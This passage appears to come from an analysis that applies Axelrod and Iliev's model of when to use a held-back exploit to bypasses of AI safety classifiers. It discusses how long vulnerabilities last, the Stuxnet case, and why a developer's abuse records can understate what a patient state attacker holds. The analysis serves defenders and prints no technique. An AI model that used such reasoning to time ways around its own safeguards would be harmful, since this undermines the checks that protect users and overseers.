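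Axelrod and Iliev cite research finding that independent researchers rediscovered only about 3% to 5% of the vulnerabilities in two web browsers over three years, so an unused software weakness could last a long time. A classifier bypass probably lasts less time, because any retraining may close it by accident. Axelrod and Iliev also apply their model to real cases, including Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. They argue that early use made sense because the worm relied on several unknown flaws that might not have lasted. But they estimated persistence and stealth after the event, so the cases illustrate the model more than they test it.

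An attacker whose stakes are always the same, as they roughly are for someone selling stolen card details, does best to use a method immediately and for as long as it works. A developer's records should therefore show fraud and spam fairly promptly. They are a much worse guide to what a state agency could do, and Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders against judging their own vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low or moderate.
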